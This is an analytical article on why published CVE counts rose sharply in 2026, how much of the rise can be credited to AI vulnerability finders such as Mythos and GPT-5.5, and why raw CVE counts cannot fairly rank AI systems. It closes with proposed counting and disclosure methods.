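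| Months | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 7,920 | 8,692 | 10% |
| March and April | 8,021 | 11,573 | 44% |
| May and June | 7,649 | 14,639 | 91% |
| July and August | 7,223 | 22,009 | 205% |
| September and October | 8,547 | 31,928 | 274% |

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it also described as capable of advanced security work. The number of published CVEs grew fastest in the following months, as expected if maintainers need weeks to fix a flaw and publish it. Epoch AI suggests that partners' early use of Mythos may also have raised the March total. But Gamblin attributes some of the March increase to the WordPress specialist Patchstack, which published 268 records on 5 March and another 248 on 25 March.

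Suppliers also credit AI. Google did so in July, and Microsoft attributed its October release of more than 1,400 fixes to large language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft's monthly totals follow the same pattern as the overall count. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) lists fewer fixes in January and February than a year earlier, then a rise to 206 in June, 622 in July and 1,411 in October, compared with 172 in October 2025.

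GitHub's evidence covers many more projects. Cyber Daily (2026) quotes Madison Oliver Ficorilli, a manager there, as saying that people reported four times as many vulnerabilities from January to March as in the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting flaws and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled. No person accounted for more than about 3% of the reports, and no project for more than about 7%, so one prolific finder or a campaign against one project can't explain the rise. A tool that suddenly became available to everyone would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that the reporters used AI.

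Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI research is undeniably behind most of the increase. VulnCheck handles many vulnerability reports, so he is well placed to notice a change, but the company also sells services for managing large numbers of vulnerabilities.

### The mix of flaws in Google's report

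Google's researchers found that half of the flaws an AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's computer.

Google also rated the flaws on its own risk scale, which is separate from CVSS. It rated 58% of the flaws found by AI as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% medium and 69% low for the other flaws. That leaves about 3% above medium in both groups, so the flaws found by AI were more often medium risk but apparently no more often high risk.

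If AI is responsible for the increase, disclosures overall should start to look more like the vulnerabilities AI finds. There are some signs of this. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports more medium-risk flaws and more that allow remote code execution. In Epoch AI's data, the share of records with a high or critical CVSS score rose from 41% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. But changes in scoring explain some of that rise, because the Linux kernel team only recently began to score its records and rates most of them high.

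Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers point AI agents at important infrastructure instead of scanning everything. A human team with the same instructions might also find more serious flaws than average, so the mix is weaker evidence than the timing.

Attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one of them, CVE-2026-1731, and attackers were using it within four days of disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But Google suspects that attackers are mainly using AI to study published patches faster. Exploitation could therefore rise even if nobody were finding more flaws.

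### Other reasons for the increase

The number of CVEs was growing long before these models existed. Epoch AI's totals rose 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Some of the 2024 growth came from the Linux kernel team's policy of assigning CVEs to a broad range of bugfixes, which began that February. The policy explains much less of the growth since 2025, because it was already in force throughout that year. It can still make the CVE count rise more when bugfixes increase, because so many of them receive CVEs.

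More organisations can also assign identifiers, as Gamblin said at the CVE Program's July forum. His analysis of 2025, reported by The Stack, already described a dramatic shift in who assigns the most identifiers. But a new CNA doesn't necessarily raise the total. MITRE published 29% fewer records in early 2026 than a year earlier, and Gamblin attributes the decline to more than 400 CNAs that now assign identifiers to flaws in their own products.

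Old flaws can also raise the total. These totals use the publication date, so a flaw from 2023 that gets an identifier in 2026 counts towards 2026. According to Gamblin, GitHub deliberately assigned CVE identifiers to advisories that previously had only a GHSA identifier, and VulnCheck assigned them to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also mentions these older records in its account of FIRST's June forecast.

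There is also more software to search. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed by August 2026, compared with fewer than 600 in all of 2025, but these are only about 2% or 3% of the year's disclosures. DefectDojo says programmers now write code faster with AI, which creates more bugs to find. If so, AI is raising the total by creating flaws as well as finding them.

### Empirical Security's test

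Empirical Security tested whether the growth had sped up and, if so, when. It used a segmented Poisson model, which suits counts of events and allows their growth rate to change at certain points. In its usual form, with one change, the model is

log(expected records in month *t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

Here *k* is the breakpoint, the month when the growth rate changes. Before it, the count grows by roughly *b* per month, so *b* = 0.02 means about 2%. Afterwards it grows by roughly *b* + *c* per month. Adding breakpoints always lets the curve follow the data more closely, so Empirical Security chose between versions with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. The criterion favours another breakpoint only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

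Empirical Security analyzed monthly CVE counts since 2017 for all CNAs together and found that growth sped up at a breakpoint in October 2022, years before Mythos. It also examined each of the 100 largest CNAs and found a recent, statistically measurable acceleration in only 24. The others had held steady, declined, or, like VulnCheck, been accelerating ever since they started. It argued that the CNAs that had been accelerating from the start were probably expanding their own capacity rather than reacting to a flood of AI reports.

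Examining CNAs individually helps because a total can hide that a few of them account for most of the growth. But the model can detect only a change in the growth rate, not its cause. A CNA that starts assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories can produce the same curve as one that receives a thousand new vulnerabilities found by AI. If a CNA's staff are already working at full capacity, its count may not accelerate even while AI reports accumulate in its queue.

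The count of 24 out of 100 also weights every CNA equally. GitHub is only one of the 100, but its increase in early 2026 equaled about four fifths of the net growth across all CNAs. The acceleration may therefore have affected more than 24% of CVE records.

Publishing in batches also causes a statistical problem. In a Poisson model, a month with 4,000 expected records should usually fall within about 130 of that number, but CNAs published 3,009 records in November 2025 and 5,432 in December. Because the model allows for so little variation, ordinary batches can look like a change in trend. Empirical Security acknowledges that monthly counts work poorly for some CNAs, such as Oracle, which releases quarterly, and that the model can't predict future totals well because it assumes exponential growth.

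The date of Empirical Security's analysis matters most, because it came after Mozilla's announcement of 271 bugs in April but before the peaks of July and August. If the monthly total had kept growing at its average rate from late 2022 to 2025, about 2% a month, CNAs would have published roughly 5,500 records in October 2026, but they published three times as many. Rerunning the test would almost certainly show another breakpoint in 2026.

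### Which CNAs account for the growth?

Gamblin's figures by CNA cover January to April 2026. The table also includes Epoch AI's total for the same months of 2025, which Gamblin does not give. Gamblin and Epoch AI both count records on the CVE List, and their totals for early 2026 differ by only 28.

| CNA | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
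| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |
| All others | 7,740 | 8,362 | +622 |
| Total | 15,941 | 20,293 | +4,352 |

The total number of published CVEs rose 27%. Without those from GitHub and VulnCheck, it hardly changed, going from 15,130 to 15,143. On that basis, AI does not seem to have raised the count by April.

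But that comparison still includes Patchstack and MITRE, whose large declines probably have more to do with their own work than with how many flaws people found. Excluding them as well gives growth of 19%. Chrome began assigning CVE identifiers to flaws it found internally that spring, so a comparison of CNAs with unchanged policies should exclude it too, which lowers the growth to 17%. Also excluding VulDB, another cataloguer whose output depends on how much it chooses to collect, lowers it to 11%.

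Of these figures, the 11% is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though some CNAs among "all others" may be new or may have changed their policies. It also excludes too much, because leaving out GitHub removes new flaws along with the old advisories, and GitHub told Garrity that the surge in findings was real. Nobody has published how much of GitHub's increase came from new flaws and how much from old advisories.

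More importantly, these four months account for only 9% of the growth between January and October. The best substitute data for the summer come from a separate analysis by Epoch AI (2026) of 21 established CNAs, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the Linux kernel team. It excludes VulnCheck, Patchstack and the advisories GitHub handles for other people's projects. Before the Mythos announcement, these 21 CNAs had never published more than about 490 high- and critical-severity flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

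Two of the 21 CNAs had changed their practices. Google had started to assign CVE identifiers to Chrome flaws it found internally, and the kernel team had started to give its records severity scores. Even if all 803 fixes in Chrome 150 and 151 and roughly 650 kernel records counted as high or critical in July, subtracting them would leave about 1,050, still twice the previous peak for all 21 CNAs. Neither these changes nor old GitHub advisories can explain that remainder. However, Epoch AI warns that people may also have been putting more effort into looking for flaws.

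### How much of the growth could be AI?

CNAs published about 49,500 more records from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The older growth trend of about 2% a month would account for roughly 11,000 of these. If GitHub and VulnCheck kept adding records at the rate of early 2026, their increase would account for another 11,000. That leaves nearly 28,000 records, or 56% of the growth, unaccounted for.

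This is a rough estimate of the part of the increase that the two main rival causes don't explain, and AI's share could be higher or lower. It could be higher because some of GitHub's increase came from new AI finds, and because the older trend already includes part of the growth of GitHub and VulnCheck. It could be lower because the remaining 28,000 also reflect Chrome's new practice, additional software and perhaps more old records after April. Still, Bressers's claim that AI is behind most of the increase seems plausible.

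The largest public list of flaws linked to AI had 1,061 entries for the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of the increase in published CVEs over those months. Google's researchers say public data undercounts what AI finds, partly because cloud companies fix some flaws without assigning them CVE identifiers. The CVE total also leaves out those flaws, so its increase could be smaller than the real growth in what AI finds.

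The total also depends on how many findings people can process. Suppose a new model finds twice as many flaws as the last one, but maintainers can fix no more than before. The number of CVEs would stay the same, and the extra flaws would sit in a backlog. If maintainers then hired more staff, the count would rise even though the model hadn't improved. Similarly, according to Help Net Security's June article, the count often falls because people were ill or on holiday.

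### Why the total can't rank models

The monthly totals can't separate one model's effect from another's. Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks apart, and flaws found with either could take months to reach the CVE List. Companies also combine models. Garrity quotes Palo Alto Networks, a security company, as saying it had used Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber for more than a month. An increase in its CVEs wouldn't show which of the three was best.

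The number of CVEs a model contributes also depends on how many people can use it. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners at first, and VulnCheck had attributed only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, less than 0.5% of the year's total. A weaker model that thousands of researchers use every day could easily contribute more.

The total also counts each flaw once, however many models could have found it. DefectDojo, which sells code analysis that uses Mythos, reports that a model about 600 times cheaper found the same FreeBSD exploit that Anthropic had showcased. That result is useful information about the cheaper model, but it doesn't raise the CVE count because the flaw already had an identifier.

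## How could a count of AI finds be made comparable?

The fairest way to compare AI finds is to count distinct flaws instead of CVE identifiers, and to publish how much code each system searched and how many reports it sent. This takes far more work than counting identifiers, and no single adjustment corrects every error. Maintainers of vulnerability databases have warned about these errors for years, mostly when discussing comparisons between products.

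### The older critique

Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation each helped to run a vulnerability database. In 2013 they gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference about the misuse of such data. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, the paper that accompanied the talk, describe four kinds of bias:

- Selection bias affects what people study. A researcher may examine only software in one language, and a database can monitor only some of the places where people disclose flaws.
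- Publication bias affects how much of the work they publish, from nothing at all to every technical detail.
- Abstraction bias, a term Christey and Martin coined, affects how many identifiers the flaws receive. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives them ten.
- Measurement bias covers mistakes in analysing a flaw, such as failing to check that it is real or misjudging its severity.

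All four biases apply to counts of AI finds. A company chooses which code its system searches and which findings to report. Mozilla groups its internal finds, while the Linux kernel team gives each fix its own CVE identifier, which is an example of abstraction bias. Christey and Martin also describe how a single researcher in 2008 caused a large spike in reports of one type of flaw by looking for it. An AI company could cause a similar spike in a project's count by scanning it for a month.

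Meneely and Keller (2025), in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, a column in Communications of the ACM, object to judging software by how many flaws its developers have fixed. They imagine a choice between two aeroplanes, one whose mechanic has found no problems and one whose mechanic has documented ten years of repairs. The repairs may well be a reason to trust the second plane. Nobody knows how many flaws a program had to begin with, so a high number of fixes can come from careless programming or from a thorough search.

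Much of this ambiguity disappears when people judge the finder rather than the software, because finding a real flaw is a success however good the software is. But the unknown total still matters, because finding ten flaws out of 12 is much more impressive than finding ten out of 1,000. Meneely and Keller compare a fix to a mouse in a trap. An empty trap may mean that there are no mice or that the bait was wrong. Similarly, if an AI system finds nothing in curl, there may be no flaws to find or the system may have missed them.

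The incentives also differ, because developers judged by fix counts have a reason to stop admitting mistakes, whereas finders judged by CVE counts have a reason to collect as many identifiers as they can. The latter has already happened in academic research on fuzzing. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviewed 150 papers, 59 of which claimed CVE identifiers, and checked 339 of those identifiers.

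| Outcome | CVE identifiers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or acknowledged by the developers | 145 | 43% |
| Still reserved, so nobody outside could check them | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the developers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

Some of the ignored reports may describe real flaws, so the share of genuine ones could be higher than 43%. But six of the identifiers belonged to one bug in the program mjs, and three others were each claimed by more than one paper. The review advises against using the number of CVE identifiers to measure real-world impact.

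A speaker at a NIST workshop on software metrics explained that a weight of 5 kg means something because it is five times a standard unit. CVE identifiers have no such standard, so 50 of them may represent more or fewer flaws than 20 do.

### Two systems that each find 100 flaws

Two hypothetical AI systems could each find 100 real flaws and end up with different numbers of CVE identifiers, depending on whose software they examined. In this example, the kernel team gives every flaw its own identifier, a browser maker groups 15 bugs under each one, the owner of a hosted service assigns none, and the maintainers of a small library assign identifiers to four flaws in ten.

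| Where the flaws are | System A: flaws | System A: identifiers | System B: flaws | System B: identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser | 30 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Hosted service | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Library | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 100 | 18 |

System A appears about two and a half times as productive. Even if system B found twice as many flaws in every project, it would have only 36 identifiers and would still appear less productive.

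### Counting fixes or root causes

Suppose each flaw has exactly one fix commit. Counting fix commits then gives 100 for each system if the counter can read the hosted service's private code history, and 80 for each if not. The public counts tie only because both systems found 20 flaws in the service. If system B had found 40 flaws there and 40 in the browser, the public count would be 80 for system A and 60 for system B.

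Counting fixes instead of CVEs avoids the errors caused by how CVEs group flaws and by projects that don't assign identifiers. But someone has to find each commit and confirm what it repairs, often from a message that doesn't mention security. The count also omits real flaws that nobody has fixed, so it understates what a system finds in abandoned projects.

The assumption of one commit per flaw also often fails. Kernel developers may copy a fix to several kernel versions, in which case only the original commit should count. A maintainer may also fix ten flaws in one large commit, or need three commits to fix a single flaw.

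Counting root causes, meaning the separate mistakes in the code, handles these cases but requires expert judgment. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for evaluating fuzzers, discusses a more mechanical method that uses patched versions of a program, each of which must fix exactly one bug. If a crash disappears in one version, the bug fixed in that version caused it.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The fuzzing review re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer that had produced many more "unique" crashes than an older one, AFL. The reviewers traced the crashes in three programs to their causes and counted four bugs found by AFL and three by MemLock.

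### Joining the databases

Combining CVE records with GHSAs and entries in the OSV database adds flaws that have no CVE identifier and shows when several identifiers refer to one flaw. If the library in the example published GHSAs for all ten of its flaws, system A's total would rise from 46 to 52 and system B's from 18 to 24. System A would still seem more than twice as productive, because combining the records doesn't correct for the browser's grouping or the service's missing identifiers.

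On 2 November, Anthropic's public list had 95 CVE identifiers and 63 GHSAs, or 158 in total. Joining the identifiers that refer to the same finding gives 98 findings, seven of which have only a GHSA.

However, merging every pair of linked entries can combine separate flaws into one. Three FreeRDP findings on the list have four CVE identifiers and three GHSAs between them, and each GHSA is linked to all three findings. Counting each identifier as a flaw gives seven, while merging all entries that share a link gives one. Anthropic counts three, and checking that requires reading the advisories.

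Other entries have no links to follow. *UNIFUZZ* used a table of keywords to help match bugs to CVE records, because the descriptions have no fixed structure and some records are incomplete or overlap. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) searched CVE records for links to bugs found by Google's fuzzing service. It found records for few of the bugs, but it may have missed some, because a record may leave out the link and an outsider may have separately requested an identifier for the same bug.

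Joining also doesn't show who deserves the credit when two companies claim the same flaw. Mosk gives each of *N* credited finders 1/*N* of a CVE, so that every CVE adds one to the total. This is right for adding companies' results together but less suitable for judging ability, since a system's achievement is no smaller when a rival finds the same flaw.

### Comparing within a CNA or a project

Reporting the identifiers by CNA takes almost no extra work. In the example, it would show system A ahead 40 to 10 in the kernel, system B ahead four to two in the browser, and a tie in the library. This removes the false overall ranking without providing a correct one.

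If readers know the CNAs' practices, they can also convert identifier counts into flaw counts. Two browser identifiers covering 15 bugs each represent 30 flaws, and four library identifiers represent ten flaws if four in ten flaws receive an identifier. Both systems then have 80 flaws. The 20 flaws in the hosted service are still missing because they have no identifiers to convert.

Real conversion rates are much less exact. Mozilla's depends partly on how many old versions it supports, curl's on how strict its security team currently is, and GitHub's on which maintainers ask for identifiers. Splitting the total also leaves small numbers, so a difference of two browser identifiers could easily be due to chance.

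Another option is to compare each project with its own earlier rate. Suppose the kernel normally gets 400 identifiers in a period and the browser gets two, which cover 30 bugs. System A's finds raise the kernel's count by 10% and double the browser's. The number of browser bugs also doubles, from 30 to 60, so grouping bugs under one identifier no longer distorts the result. But there is no obvious way to combine a 10% rise in one project with a 100% rise in another, and either increase may include flaws that other people found.

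This method also needs several years of data and a CNA that hasn't changed its practice. Lbath and colleagues compared January to October 2026 with the same months of 2025. Suppliers and projects published 2.8 times as many records for their own software, while third-party CNAs published 1.6 times as many. The researchers suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. That is plausible, but some of the 2.8-fold rise comes from Chrome's new practice of assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities it finds internally.

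The share of critical and high-severity records still rose when it was recalculated as if each CNA had kept its 2025 share of the total. The arrival of new CNAs therefore doesn't explain the rise, though a change in how an existing CNA scores its flaws might.

### Waiting for late identifiers

A system that finished its search in January will usually have more identifiers by June than one that finished in May, even if both found the same number of flaws. A fair comparison would include only flaws reported before a cut-off date and check whether each had received an identifier after the same length of time.

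The length of the wait affects which finds are counted. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to suppliers, gives them 120 days to fix each one. Lbath and colleagues checked 1,417 of the programme's advisories and found that, each year from 2016 to 2026, suppliers took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix. A 90-day wait would therefore miss more than half of these fixes. Chrome's developers took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder, so a short wait would favour systems that search Chrome.

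Waiting removes most of the advantage of starting early, but the results may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Even after a wait, some identifiers never appear. CNAs had assigned all 88 of the reserved identifiers in the fuzzing review before 2023, but their records were still not public when the reviewers checked.

Mosk measures the delay from the day a CNA reserves an identifier to the day it publishes the record. Both dates are in the public data, but this measure leaves out any time between the report and the request for an identifier. Measuring from the date of the report would be better for comparing finders, if they published that date.

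### Publishing hashes in advance

A finder can publish a document's hash, or digital fingerprint, before it is safe to reveal the document. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the finder can't rewrite the details later without anyone noticing.

For each finding, Anthropic hashes a file that includes the project, the code version, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration. Anthropic normally publishes the file once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash with a standard method, SHA-3-512, and check it against the public ledger. Anthropic's policy is never to remove a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can see how many entries it later withdrew.

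This makes it much harder for a company to claim a flaw after reading someone else's advisory, or to quietly drop its failures. A computer can produce the hashes automatically, so the main work is keeping the ledger accurate for months.

A hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, that an AI found it without help, or that two entries describe different flaws. About 28% of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger in November were duplicates or withdrawn, so the number of hashes is a poor count of finds. Anthropic says the ledger's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at that time to prove the date.

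### Adding what the search cost

None of these changes to the count shows how much effort the finds took. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the example of an early Firefox project in which Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 vulnerabilities from those reports, so someone had to review about five reports for each vulnerability. A system that produced 22 vulnerabilities from 30 reports would have the same count but require far less review.

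A comparison by Lbath and colleagues shows that the ranking of two systems can depend on whether one uses the number of flaws fixed or the share of reported flaws fixed. XBOW leads on the number and Google's Big Sleep agent on the share. Companies had fixed 130 of the 1,060 flaws (12%) that XBOW reported through HackerOne, while developers had fixed 82 of the 87 (94%) that Big Sleep reported. These figures don't establish which system is better, because XBOW's date from June 2025 and Big Sleep's from October 2026, and the two worked on different software.

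Testing both systems on the same code would remove much of this difficulty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) does this with flaws that AI had already found and that have CVE identifiers. Each configuration searched the code four times under identical conditions, and 62% of the successful results came from flaws that the configuration found in only some of its four runs. A single scan can therefore make the better system look worse, so the paper recommends reporting results over repeated runs, along with the number of findings sent for review.

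The benchmark uses only flaws that one company found, and these may suit some systems more than others. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that finding a known flaw again can be much easier than discovering it, especially if the test points the system to the right part of the program.

### When is a CVE count a lower bound?

A CVE count is a lower bound on the number of real flaws a system found if each identifier refers to a different real flaw and the system found every flaw counted. The true number may be higher because one identifier can cover several bugs, and some bugs are fixed without getting an identifier.

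When these conditions don't hold, the count needs to be reduced:

real flaws found ≥ *C* − *D* − *N* − *W*

Here *C* is the number of published identifiers, *D* the number of extra identifiers for flaws already counted, *N* the number that name no real flaw, and *W* the number for flaws that someone else found. An identifier that falls under more than one of *D*, *N* and *W* should be subtracted only once.

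Suppose a company claims 100 identifiers. CNAs have rejected three, another four are duplicates, and five are disputed. Removing the rejected identifiers and the duplicates leaves 93. If the disputes are unresolved, the lower bound is 88, assuming those 88 are all valid.

If only exploitable flaws count as real, the number of kernel CVE identifiers is no longer a lower bound.

Other evidence can sometimes show that a flawed count is still useful. The 95 CVE identifiers on Anthropic's list probably represent only 92 to 94 flaws that Claude found, because of the doubled findings described earlier. But maintainers had patched 629 of Claude's finds by then, so 95 is still a very safe lower bound on the total number it found.

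Lbath and colleagues apply the idea to AI as a whole. They found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that named an AI system as a finder, up from 268 in 2025. They call the count a lower bound because most records name no tool. That is reasonable if the count is of records in which AI played some part. It is less certain if the count is of flaws that AI discovered, because a credit can overstate the model's role.

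### What a report should disclose

Pesoli and colleagues propose a set of figures that every report on an AI search should include, from the number of raw candidates to the hours maintainers spent on review. Lbath and colleagues ask finders to publish how many targets and reports their results come from. A report that uses CVE counts should disclose at least:

- every CVE identifier, the CNA that assigned it, whether it is reserved, published, disputed or rejected, and the date of the count
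- the number of distinct flaws behind the identifiers, including grouped bugs and duplicates
- the number of real flaws without a CVE identifier, and how many of them have a GHSA
- the numbers of candidates, reports sent, reports accepted and flaws fixed, all for the same search
- the projects searched, including those where the system found nothing, with the model version, number of runs and cost
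- what people contributed, and whether anyone else claims the same flaws
- any identifiers that the finder assigned itself
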